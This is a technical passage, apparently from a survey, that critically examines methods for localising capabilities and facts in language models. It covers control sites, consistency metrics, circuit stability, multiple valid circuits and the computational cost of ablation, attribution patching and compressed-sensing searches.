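Selecting many components makes the problem worse. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) fine-tuned circuits for arithmetic and other tasks, varying the number of trainable components from 500 to 4,000. As the circuits grew, the procedure became more like fine-tuning the whole model. The paper concludes that good results at that scale provide very little evidence about whether localisation helped.

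An experiment is informative only if it also tests other sites of the same size. Huang and colleagues did this for code and found that training random neurons produced most of the gain.

The control sites should match the located site in more than their number of weights. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), in which a language model agent prunes and edits a smaller model, includes good examples. When the agent removed 55 per cent of the neurons, the researchers compared its choice with random masks that removed as many neurons from each layer as the agent had. When the agent edited particular columns of weights, they made random changes of the same size, both in those columns and in other columns of the same layers.

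The masks are a fair test of location because they differ only in the choice of neurons. The controls for the edit are weaker evidence, since a careful edit will probably beat a random one at any site. A stronger control would be an equally careful edit at each alternative site.

The number of control sites also matters. *Scalpel and Brush* used three random masks, so even if the agent's choice were no better than random, it would beat all three a quarter of the time. Lowering that chance to 5 per cent would require 19 random masks.

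## How consistency is measured

An ablation score applies to one selection of components. If a slightly different search would have picked other components, even a good score is weak evidence of where the capability is. To test consistency, researchers repeat the search with one thing changed and compare the selections.

| What changes between searches | What disagreement could mean |
|---|---|
| The wording of one prompt | The location depends on the wording, or scores from a single prompt are too noisy |
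| The half of the dataset | The dataset has too few examples |
| The dataset, for the same capability | The method found something specific to one dataset, such as its answer format, or the "capability" is really several skills |
| The random seed or a setting | An arbitrary choice determined part of the selection |
| The method | One method is wrong, or the methods measure different things, such as necessity and sufficiency |

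The seed here controls random choices in the search. Retraining the model from another seed is a different experiment, which would show whether models with the same architecture and training data end up with the same attention heads. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) tests this by comparing which tokens the heads attend to. Comparing head numbers wouldn't work, because head 5 in one trained model need not correspond to head 5 in another.

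A selection can also be consistent and still matter little to the behaviour, as in the grammar study of Kryvosheieva and colleagues.

### Overlap, chance and rank correlation

Suppose two searches each select k units out of N, and s of the units are the same. Then

overlap = s / k

intersection over union = s / (2k − s)

chance-corrected overlap = (overlap − k/N) / (1 − k/N)

Intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, is the number of units in both selections divided by the number in either. The term k/N is the average overlap between random selections. Chance-corrected overlap is therefore 1 for identical selections and averages 0 for random ones.

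In an invented example, one search ranks ten heads in the order A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I, J, and another ranks them A, B, F, C, G, D, E, H, I, J. Their top fives share A, B and C. The second column of figures below comes from a real case. Bair and colleagues searched the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B for those that matter most on GSM8K, once by repeating the full search after each removal and once by ranking all the heads after a single pass. These top fives also shared three heads.

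| Measure | 10 heads | 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| IoU | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Overlap expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| Chance-corrected overlap | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Sharing three heads out of five is impressive when there are 1,024 to choose from, but hardly better than chance when there are ten.

The correction assumes that every unit is equally likely to be picked. If a method only picks heads from one layer of 32, random picks from that layer would overlap by 16 per cent. A fairer baseline draws its random selections from the same layers the method picked from.

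Rank correlation compares the complete rankings. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's two ranks. For the ten heads, Σd² is 22 and ρ is 0.87, which looks much better than a corrected overlap of 0.20. The two searches agree on the last three heads and differ only slightly in the middle, but those slight differences decide which heads make the top five. In a real model, most heads have little effect on any given task, so their order can dominate the correlation even though nobody cares about it.

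IoU also falls when selections differ in size. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) lists the heads selected in three runs with different seeds. One run selected eight heads and another selected six. Five of the six were also among the eight, but the IoU is only 5/9, or 0.56.

### Unrelated tasks as a control

A method that always returned the same units would be perfectly consistent and completely uninformative. Researchers can detect this by also measuring overlap between unrelated tasks. Suppose one method's selections overlap by 0.90 between two maths datasets and by 0.88 between maths and poetry. It is mostly finding popular units, which score highly on everything. Another method, with overlaps of 0.50 and 0.05, is less consistent but tells us more about maths. (Huang and colleagues also report overlap between tasks for their capability neurons.)

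Bair and colleagues publish lists of heads for Llama 3.1 8B that allow this comparison. In their most thorough search, three of the top five heads for GSM8K were also on the list for plain arithmetic, one was on the list for rhyming, and none were on the list for Python programming. Including the universal heads, which they had already filtered out, would have raised all of these overlaps.

Head 14 in layer 31 is a less obvious popular head that remained after filtering. It appears in the lists for arithmetic, hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but not in those for GSM8K. The first three benchmarks are multiple choice, so the head may be involved in choosing an option.

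Agreement between datasets can also depend on the model. In Llama 3.2 1B, the top five heads for GSM8K did not overlap with the top five for arithmetic. Removing the GSM8K heads lowered arithmetic accuracy only from 51.7 to 49.7 per cent, a far smaller drop than in the 8B model. The GSM8K heads in the smaller model may therefore help with understanding word problems or writing out the steps rather than with calculation.

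### Facts and their paraphrases

Dai and colleagues kept only the knowledge neurons that appeared for most wordings of a fact, so their final sets don't show how many neurons had failed to reappear. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, examined each wording separately. They used a dataset of 27,610 facts and three versions of integrated gradients, and scored each fact by

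consistency = neurons found for at least two wordings / neurons found for any wording

Suppose three wordings of a fact give the neurons {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 5, 6, 7} and {2, 8, 9, 10}. Two of the ten neurons, 1 and 2, appear more than once, so consistency is 2/10, or 0.2, even though no neuron appears for all three wordings. Chen and colleagues called a fact inconsistent only if it scored below 0.1, and many facts did despite this lenient threshold.

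| Model | Inconsistent facts, using Dai and colleagues' method | Inconsistent facts, according to all three methods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 42% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84% | 77% |

Even the "consistent" facts in Llama 3 had an average consistency score of only 0.16 with Dai and colleagues' method, so the method found most of their neurons with only one wording of the fact. The agreement between methods is less reassuring than it seems, because all three apply integrated gradients to one prompt at a time and could be affected by the same noise.

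The erasure experiment is better evidence that wording matters. Chen and colleagues zeroed the weights of the neurons they had found for one wording of a fact. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3, erasure scored 0.34 on that wording but 0.04 on the others. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. Zeroing all the neurons found across the wordings of an inconsistent fact raised the score on the other wordings to 0.40, but it increased the model's perplexity by 105 per cent, so it did a lot of damage to the model in general.

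Chen and colleagues conclude that location often depends on the query rather than the fact. They call their account query localisation: different wordings use different neurons, and attention selects which ones become active. When they suppressed the strongest attention scores, the activations of the neurons found for that query fell, while those of neurons found for other wordings barely changed. This fits their account, but attention also brings the subject's name to the neurons, so suppressing it should lower their activations somewhat even if they were tied to the fact rather than its wording.

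Chen and colleagues' improved selection method suggests that inconsistent facts have some neurons shared across wordings after all. It scores a neuron by 0.7 times its average over all wordings minus 0.3 times its standard deviation. A neuron that scores 0.4 on each of three wordings gets 0.28, while one that scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 has the same average but gets 0.17. Erasing the neurons chosen this way scored 0.30 on other wordings of inconsistent facts in Llama 3, and perplexity rose by only 9 per cent. A single prompt may therefore be too noisy to reveal the shared neurons. However, the same wordings seem to have been used for selection and testing, and new wordings would be a harder test.

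*One Mind, Many Tongues* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to seven languages by measuring how much a neuron's score varies between languages as well as between rephrasings.

### Low recall with a large effect

To check their compressed-sensing method on Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues compared its results with those of the single-pass search, which tests the heads one by one. Recall is the share of that search's top heads that compressed sensing also found. The figures are averages over three seeds on GSM8K:

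| Evaluations | Recall of top 2 | Recall of top 5 | Recall of top 10 | Change in accuracy after removing five heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | −40.6 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 | −44.1 |
| 300 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.27 | −52.4 |

With 100 evaluations, the search missed two thirds of the top five heads, yet removing the heads it chose still roughly halved the model's accuracy. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads account for most of this drop. Removing only head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15 lowers accuracy by about 35 points. The other heads affect accuracy so little that their ranking is mostly noise.

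Suppose disabling each of the true top five heads lowers accuracy by 20, 15, 3, 2 and 1 points respectively. A search that finds the first two and three irrelevant heads has a recall of 0.4, but those two heads account for 35 of the 41 points, or 85 per cent. Weighting each head by its effect would therefore better measure how well the search worked.

This doesn't fully explain the result at 100 evaluations. A recall of 0.33 over three runs is 5 matches out of 15. If every run had found both dominant heads, there would have been at least 6 matches, so at least one run missed at least one of them.

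The one-by-one search is also an imperfect reference, because it shared only three of its top five heads with the more thorough search. A recall much above 0.6 would therefore be surprising. In the extreme case of swearing, four search methods all ranked the same head first but had no other head in common. Removing that head alone cut the number of swear words by 82 per cent.

### Resampled data and changed settings

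Statisticians often use the bootstrap to see how much a result depends on the particular examples in a dataset. It draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with some examples appearing several times and others not at all. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) used 100 such datasets to test EAP-IG, the gradient method for scoring edges. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, matching verbs to subjects, and completing a year so that it is later than one in the prompt.

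The average IoU between circuits was 0.56, which for circuits of equal size means they shared about 72 per cent of their edges. Results varied a lot between models and tasks. Circuit error in the next table is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Model | Task | IoU | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Indirect objects | 0.67 | 0.11 |
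| GPT-2 small | Verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Later year | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Indirect objects | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The circuit with the perfect score has only one edge. Two of the Llama circuits scored very low, but they also disagreed with the model on most inputs, so their instability doesn't show that a circuit that works would be unstable too. GPT-2's circuit for indirect objects is probably the fairest example. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit needs an IoU of at least 0.8 to be called stable. Of all the combinations they tested with the bootstrap, only the one-edge circuit reached that threshold.

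Circuits were more stable across newly generated datasets (0.79) and paraphrased prompts (0.80). Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust than individual edges. But on the indirect-object task in Llama 3.2 1B, circuit error was also much lower with new datasets (0.15 instead of 0.66). Resampling alone should not cause such a large difference, so the experiments may have differed in some other way.

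Part of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues patched edges one at a time in GPT-2, without any gradient estimate, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over many prompts reduces this variation, but small differences that remain can still change which edges pass the cutoff and therefore which circuit is found. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.98, and each has a standard deviation of half its average. With 100 prompts, each measured average has a standard error of about 0.05. If the errors are independent, the weaker edge will outrank the stronger one in about 39 per cent of datasets.

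The circuit found also depended on the method's settings. For the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges with almost the same circuit error, 0.20 and 0.19. They shared three edges, for an IoU of 0.09. The difference in size limited the IoU to at most 0.36, but three shared edges is still low when the smaller circuit has ten.

However, the searches were far from random. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once for the same task in GPT-2, the 330 resulting circuits together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges, and 44 edges appeared in at least half of the circuits. The circuits seem to share a fairly stable core of edges while the rest vary, much like the maths heads in Llama.

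Larger units tend to give more stable results. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) searched for circuits using five random seeds in two protein language models, which process amino acid sequences instead of words. In ESM-3, 83 per cent of the heads that appeared in any of the five circuits appeared in at least four, compared with 36 per cent of neurons. In ESM-C, the figures were 82 and 18 per cent.

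Instability can also suggest that there is little to find. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) selected attention heads in several image encoders. In CLIP, the head rankings from three seeds had correlations of at least 0.989. In InternVL, the IoU between two runs fell to 0.25 in the deepest selected layer, and intervening on the selected heads had no effect.

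### Several circuits for one behaviour

Sometimes searches disagree because there is more than one right answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, they could describe the neurons in each circuit as logic gates in 536 different ways.

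The median number of explanations, counting each combination of circuit and description, rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. The number fell when the researchers trained a network on several logic functions at once, at least up to four. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Language models are much larger but also learn far more tasks, so it is hard to predict from these results how many explanations they allow.

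These counts probably overstate how many different mechanisms there are. Adding a useless edge to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit, so many of the 85 may be near-duplicates. The test also checks only whether a circuit is sufficient. A stricter test would require that the components left out have no effect in the full network, which would rule out circuits that omit a working backup.

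Méloux and colleagues point out that predicting or controlling a model may not require a unique explanation. Removing a dangerous capability is harder because an engineer has to find every route that can produce it.

### Telling noise from multiple answers

Suppose two searches return selections A and B, which share few components. Removing A and B separately and together can help explain why they overlap so little. The table gives invented necessity scores.

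| Situation | Remove A | Remove B | Remove only what they share | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes, each sufficient alone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Two links in one chain | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A small core plus irrelevant components | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two selections that miss the capability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

If the model has two alternative routes, or a chain with two links, the searches disagree because of how the model works, and both selections are partly right. Backup heads in GPT-2 are an example of alternative routes. A chain might explain why Kadir and colleagues found different sets of heads that were equally damaging to remove. The maths heads in Llama 3.1 8B fit the pattern of a small core, where the method is reliable about the important heads and unreliable about the rest. The method has failed altogether only when both selections are wrong.

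Another check is to repeat the search with more prompts, which reduces sampling noise but doesn't remove a second sufficient route from a model that has one. In GPT-2, the IoU scores that Méloux and colleagues measured sometimes formed separate clusters, as they would if the search were switching between distinct circuits. They caution that a few edges close to the cutoff could produce the same pattern. Using many more prompts would help distinguish these explanations, because borderline edges should settle on one side of the cutoff unless their true effects are almost equal to it.

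## How much computation each method needs

Researchers have to repeat a search many times to check whether the location it finds is accurate and consistent, so the computation each search needs limits how well they can check it. Rerunning a search on 100 resamples of the data is practical if each run takes a minute, but not if it takes a week.

### Units of cost

A forward pass, which runs the model on a text, takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or about 15 billion operations per token in Llama 3.1 8B. A backward pass takes about as many operations as a forward pass if it computes gradients only for activations, and about twice as many if it also computes them for weights.

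The number of passes depends on the number of examples and the length of the answers. A model needs a forward pass for every token it generates, and these passes have to run one after another. Methods that train a mask repeat their passes at every training step.

Many papers report the number of "evaluations" instead, which can be very misleading because evaluations differ so much in size. One evaluation can be a single pass over the four tokens of the prompt "226 – 68 =". In Bair and colleagues' head search, one evaluation measures the model's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems. If each solution takes 200 tokens, that is 20,000 generated tokens, or 5,000 times as many as in the arithmetic prompt, without counting the questions.

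Memory is a separate limit, because a backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass and the GPU has to keep them. When Wiest and colleagues tested an image classifier, computing gradients for every new image used a peak of 4.55 GB. Looking up approximate scores in a table of stored gradients used 0.44 GB and was 3.7 times as fast. But counting the time needed to build the table, this approach saved time only after about 15,000 images, so it would not help a researcher who wants to locate one capability once.

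### Counting passes

Testing every part of Llama 3.1 8B separately takes 32 ablations for layers, 1,024 for heads and 458,752 for neurons, and each ablation requires a run over the whole evaluation set. If each run took a minute, the layers would take about half an hour, the heads 17 hours and the neurons 319 days.

Testing each token position separately multiplies the computation again. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights.

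The next table compares the main methods on Llama 3.1 8B for prompts with one-token answers. It counts forward and backward passes equally.

| Method | Passes for one prompt | Passes for 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating every layer | 32 | 3,200 |
| Ablating every head | 1,024 | 102,400 |
| Ablating every neuron | 458,752 | 45.9 million |
| Attribution patching, all components | 3 | 300 |
| EAP-IG with 10 steps, all edges | 22 | 2,200 |
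| Integrated gradients with 20 steps, one layer at a time | 1,280 | 128,000 |
| ACDC, with one input per head | 543,281 | 54.3 million |
| Learned mask, 3,000 steps of 32 prompts | – | 384,000 |

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components the model has. Integrated gradients needs a forward and a backward pass at each of its 20 steps, and scaling one layer at a time repeats this 32 times. The method of Huang and colleagues also repeats the calculation for every token of the answer, so a 50-token piece of code would take 64,000 passes.

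ACDC tests each edge on the whole dataset, and it can't test them all in parallel because each deletion changes the model for the next test. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) says that the computation ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of nodes. But the algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* visits each edge only once, so doubling the number of nodes requires about four times as much computation. That is still too slow for large models. CodeLlama-13B has 3.88 million edges, so at one second per edge the search would take 45 days.

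### The cost of learned masks

The amount of computation needed to learn a mask depends mainly on how long the experimenter trains it. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) trained masks on edges and report that their method was faster than earlier ones on a dataset of 100,000 examples. *PAHQ* (2025) points out that the software always runs 3,000 training steps, regardless of dataset size. This setting keeps the running time flat, so the running time doesn't show how long the mask would need to converge on a larger dataset.

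Masks on edges also need a lot of memory. The model normally adds each component's output to one running total, but an edge mask has to include or exclude each output separately, so the GPU must store them all. For Llama 3.1 8B, the GPU stores 1,057 lists of 4,096 numbers for each token, or about 8.7 MB at two bytes per number. A 100-token prompt would need almost 0.9 GB, in addition to everything else that training has to store.

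The extra computation can produce smaller circuits. On a version of the indirect-object task with 30 sentence templates, Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits in GPT-2 that were as faithful as those from the next-best method but had 2.65 times fewer edges. By spreading the training over several GPUs, they also found circuits in CodeLlama-13B that matched the full model on a logic task with about 1,600 of its edges (0.04 per cent).

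### What the fast estimates miss

Attribution patching can give an important component a score near zero, either because of saturation, as in the earlier tanh example, or because the component has opposing effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the logit difference by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the decrease by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

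Kramár and colleagues developed a version called AtP\* to deal with both problems. For attention, it recalculates where each head attends after a patch and uses gradients only for the rest of the model, which takes less computation than two extra forward passes. To reduce cancellation, it blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates, which takes one extra backward pass per layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the total rises from 3 passes to at most 37, still far fewer than ablating every head would require.

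The AtP\* paper compared methods by how much computation they needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including the computation used to check candidates by exact patching. If a method's estimates rank a true top-ten neuron 500th, the researcher has to check 500 neurons to find it. An unimportant neuron with a high estimate adds only one unnecessary check. In models with up to 12 billion weights, attribution patching found the important components with less computation than the alternatives, which included patching random groups, and AtP\* reduced the computation further.

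The AtP\* paper recommends AtP\* for a single pair of prompts, but plain attribution patching for neurons when the researcher averages over many prompts, because cancellation tends to vary from prompt to prompt. For whole layers, it suggests ordinary patching. There are few layers to test, and gradients may poorly predict the effect of replacing a whole layer's output because the change is large.

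Attribution patching can rank edges usefully even when its estimates of the size of their effects are quite wrong. Syed and colleagues found that attribution scores explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the exact effects of patching edges in a small model that completes Python documentation. Yet the method matched manually identified circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching had kept improved the results further.

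The fast methods seem to be worse at finding small circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in models with more than 160 million weights, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99 per cent. EAP-IG scores each edge independently, so the highest-scoring edges may not join up into a working circuit. This is less of a problem for larger circuits, which count for most of the score in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark.

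### Correcting the estimates

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the nonlinear response of later layers. They correct for it by also measuring how fast the gradient changes:

corrected effect = δ · g + ½ × δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the component's activation, g is the gradient, and H is the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes. For large changes, the method divides δ into K steps and applies the correction at each one.

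In the earlier example, m = tanh(a) and patching lowers a from 3 to 0. The table shows how many passes each method needs for this one component, once the activation to copy in is known.

| Method | Change in m | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | −0.995 | 1 |
| Attribution patching | −0.03 | 2 |
| One corrected step | −0.12 | 3 |
| Average slope at 10 points | −0.85 | 20 |
| Five corrected steps | −0.98 | 15 |

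Five corrected steps give better results than ten ordinary ones and need fewer passes. Zhang and Wang report that five corrected steps reduced the error by up to 82 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B. They estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models of this size or larger.

The table also shows a problem with their argument. Attribution patching uses the same passes for all components, but their formula treats each component separately, because correcting them all at once would mix in interactions between components. Exact patching of one component takes a single forward pass, so it should need less computation than the correction and be more accurate. The 25 GPU-days are also a poor guide to how much computation EAP-IG needs, because EAP-IG computes its gradients for all edges together.

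Ablating neurons takes less computation if you first use attribution patching to choose 1,000 candidates and then ablate only those. On 100 prompts, this would take 100,300 passes, about as many as ablating every head. Ablating every neuron would take 457 times as many. However, attribution patching may leave an important neuron out of the 1,000.

### Measured running times

Running times depend on hardware and software, so the most useful comparisons come from within one study. For the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, Sun and colleagues' exact weight-patching test took about 95,000 times as long as their gradient estimate. This is the same order of magnitude as expected from the number of passes each method needs.

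Even a fast estimate takes a lot of computation when a procedure repeats it many times. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains a model to concentrate a behaviour in a smaller circuit, and repeatedly ranks edges with EAP-IG to do so. On one A100 GPU, the runs took between 20 minutes for GPT-2 and 17.5 hours for Qwen3-4B, with a median of about three hours. Most of this time went on ranking and evaluation. These times cover the whole training procedure, so one EAP-IG search should take much less.

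### Searching for heads with fewer evaluations

Bair and colleagues compared four ways of finding five important heads in Llama 3.1 8B: the full greedy search, which retests every head after each removal; a single-pass ("one-shot") version of that search; and compressed sensing with either purely random or balanced ("stratified") groups. The table gives the drop in score after removing the five heads, with the number of evaluations in brackets. For swearing, the drop is the percentage reduction in swear words.

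| Search | GSM8K | Python code (MBPP) | Rhyming | Swearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 55.4 (5,120) | 20.0 (5,120) | 59.3 (5,120) | 87.5 (5,120) |
| One-shot greedy | 47.9 (1,024) | 17.0 (1,024) | 43.4 (1,024) | 59.9 (1,024) |
| Compressed sensing, random | 39.5 (200) | 9.4 (200) | 28.3 (100) | 85.4 (400) |
| Compressed sensing, stratified | 48.4 (100) | 16.0 (200) | 34.5 (100) | 85.4 (200) |

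On GSM8K, stratified compressed sensing appears to match one-shot search with a tenth as many evaluations and to come within seven points of greedy search with a fiftieth as many. But its score of 48.4 seems to come from a good run, because the average over three seeds with the same number of evaluations was 40.6. On rhyming, greedy search did much better, perhaps because retesting the heads after each removal reveals any that act as backups.

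The evaluation counts also seem to leave out the evaluations needed to choose the settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 evaluations, each with three group sizes. Running all nine searches takes 1,800 evaluations, more than one-shot search needs in total. The method therefore needs fewer evaluations than one-shot search only if a researcher can reuse settings from another task, but the best settings for Llama 3.1 8B differed between maths, code and rhyming.

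One-shot search could also use less computation by testing each head on fewer problems. Ten problems per head would take 10,240 written solutions, about as many as 100 evaluations on 100 problems. The results would be noisy, but a head that lowers accuracy by 28 points might still stand out. This smaller search would be a fairer baseline than 1,024 full evaluations.

ProxySPEX, a related method, also estimates how heads interact. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, removing the heads it found with 500 evaluations lowered accuracy by 41.9 points. Removing the heads that compressed sensing found lowered accuracy by 41.1 points with 300 evaluations and 34.1 with 100.

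However, ProxySPEX searched only the 96 heads in layers 14 to 16, while compressed sensing searched all 1,024. This made ProxySPEX's search easier, because those three layers contain the two heads that matter most for maths. Ablating the 96 heads one by one would have taken only 96 evaluations, so using 500 makes sense only if interactions between heads matter. But the original ProxySPEX experiments used 5,000 evaluations for each group of three layers, so 500 may have been too few to estimate those interactions well.

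### From heads to neurons

Compressed-sensing theory suggests why so few evaluations can be enough. If only k of N components matter and their effects add up, the number of measurements needed grows in proportion to

k × log(N / k)

Using natural logarithms and a constant factor of 1, finding 5 of 1,024 heads would take 5 × log(204.8), or about 27 measurements. The 100 evaluations used for GSM8K are almost four times as many, which is reasonable because the theory doesn't specify the constant and real measurements are noisy.

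Four heads have as many weights as 427 neurons. Finding 427 of 458,752 neurons would take 427 × log(458,752 / 427), or about 3,000 evaluations, before adding a safety factor. With the same safety factor as for the heads, the search would take roughly 11,000 evaluations, about 40 times fewer than testing every neuron.

The neuron figure is an extrapolation, since Bair and colleagues tested only heads, and there is good reason to doubt that it would hold. Accuracy on 100 problems can change only in steps of one point. Disabling a single maths head can lower accuracy by 28 points, but if 427 neurons shared a 40-point drop equally, each would account for less than a tenth of a point. Detecting such small effects would take many more problems per evaluation, or a more sensitive measure such as the probability of the correct answer. There could also be far more than 427 important neurons. Nikankin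 and colleagues kept 200 neurons in each of 16 layers for arithmetic, and for 3,200 neurons the formula gives about 16,000 measurements before any safety factor.

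## A published comparison of neurons, layers and circuits, re-examined

Few papers compare neurons, layers and circuits directly, but Huang and colleagues did so before introducing their method for finding capability neurons. They tested knowledge neurons, causal tracing and knowledge circuits on the same facts, and concluded that capabilities can be localised but single facts can't. In their final table, their own method has an overlap of 96.4 per cent, compared with 37.3 per cent for the best of the other three. But the two figures come from very different tests, and most of the gap could be due to the different amounts of data used for each.

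### One fact in five wordings

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 facts from CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one four times. For example, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" became "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is", with "French" as the answer to both. The researchers ran each method on every wording in GPT-J and compared the selections in pairs. They reasoned that a method that finds where the model stores a fact should find the same place for every wording.

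| Method | What it selected for one wording | Overlap between wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | 15.3 neurons on average | 37.3% |
| Causal tracing | The three layers with the highest scores | 32.7% |
| Knowledge circuits | A circuit with 1.6% of the model's weights on average | 7.2% |

The paper's introduction instead gives 37.3 per cent for causal tracing, 27.5 for knowledge neurons and 32.7 for circuits. The conference slides by Huang and colleagues match the table above, so the introduction is probably wrong.

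It is unclear what the 7.2 per cent for circuits measures. The paper says the test depends on whether the circuits "are the same". If this means identical, two circuits that share 290 of their 300 edges would fail, and the figure can't be compared with the other two.

The test also leaves out a step that each original method relied on. Dai and colleagues filtered their neurons by comparing prompts with different wordings, Meng and colleagues averaged their tracing results over many facts, and Yao and colleagues built each circuit for a whole relation. Leaving out these steps is reasonable for testing whether one prompt is enough to locate a fact, but the low overlaps then apply to one-prompt versions of the methods.

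Even the 37.3 per cent overlap may have little to do with facts. All five wordings have the same answer, so some of the shared neurons might promote the word "French" in any context. Comparing prompts about different people whose mother tongue is French would show how much of the overlap comes from the answer alone.

### Doubling, zeroing and editing

Huang and colleagues ran the reliability tests on GPT-J with zsRE, a dataset of factual questions. They doubled or zeroed the activations of the located neurons, did the same to an equal number of random neurons, and counted how often the probability of the correct answer moved in the expected direction.

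| Result | Located neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling raised the probability | 85.1% | 72.3% |
| Zeroing lowered the probability | 72.4% | 82.6% |

The paper describes the two sets of neurons as similar. But if each figure came from 1,000 facts (the paper doesn't give the number), both gaps would be more than five standard errors wide, so neither would be due to chance. The located neurons did better than random ones in the doubling test and worse in the zeroing test, which is odd if the located neurons store the fact.

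Counting how many facts change in each direction leaves out the size of each change. Suppose that zeroing the located neurons lowers the probability by 0.20 for 72 per cent of facts and raises it by 0.05 for the rest. The average fall is 0.13. If zeroing random neurons lowers the probability by 0.001 for 83 per cent of facts and raises it by 0.001 for the rest, the average fall is only 0.0007. The random neurons would score higher on the count even though they hardly affect the answer. Dai and colleagues instead reported the average size of the change.

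Zeroing a neuron with a positive score should lower the probability of the answer, but zeroing the located neurons raised it for 27.4 per cent of facts. This is still a problem for knowledge neurons. One possible reason is that the experimenters zeroed about 15 neurons together, and the combined effect isn't simply the sum of the separate effects. Another is that the software scaled whole layers when it computed the scores.

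Huang and colleagues edited facts with ROME at every layer of GPT-J and found that other layers worked about as well as the one ROME normally uses. This agrees with the more detailed study by Hase and colleagues.

The comparison ran each circuit alone and counted a success only if the correct answer was the model's first choice. The circuits recalled 12.3 per cent of the facts. Yao and colleagues had reported an average of 47 per cent for their circuits, but they counted a success whenever the correct answer was in the top ten. The 12.3 per cent is hard to judge without the full model's score. If GPT-J ranked the correct answer first for only 25 per cent of the questions, the circuits would have kept about half of its accuracy.

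### The same sum as arithmetic and as code

The next experiment was meant to separate the content of a prompt from the skill it requires. Huang and colleagues wrote 1,000 pairs of prompts such as "provides the correct answer for 1+1=?" and "programs Python code for 1+1=?". Both prompts in a pair contain the same sum, but one calls for arithmetic and the other for programming. They located neurons for each prompt with the knowledge-neuron method and reported three overlaps:

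- 15.6 per cent between the two prompts in a pair
- 7.3 per cent among all the arithmetic prompts
- 8.6 per cent among all the programming prompts

They take the last two figures as a sign that prompts requiring the same skill share neurons. But the formula for the first figure averages over pairs of prompts, while the formula for the other two counts only neurons selected for all 1,000 prompts, which is a far stricter requirement. Suppose each neuron in a group has a 99 per cent chance of being selected for any given prompt. Two prompts would then share 99 per cent of their neurons on average, but the chance that a particular neuron is selected for all 1,000 prompts would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent.

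Two arithmetic prompts must therefore overlap by at least 7.3 per cent on average, and they could overlap by much more. If their actual average overlap, which is unknown, were higher than the 15.6 per cent for pairs that share only the sum, the skill would matter more than the sum.

The formula also divides by the total number of neurons in the model. In GPT-J, an overlap of 15.6 per cent would then mean that two prompts shared about 72,000 neurons, which is impossible if the method selects around 15. Huang and colleagues presumably divided by the number of selected neurons instead. Then 7.3 or 8.6 per cent of 15 neurons is about one neuron that appears for every prompt. This might be the same neuron for arithmetic and programming, and it might also appear for prompts about anything else.

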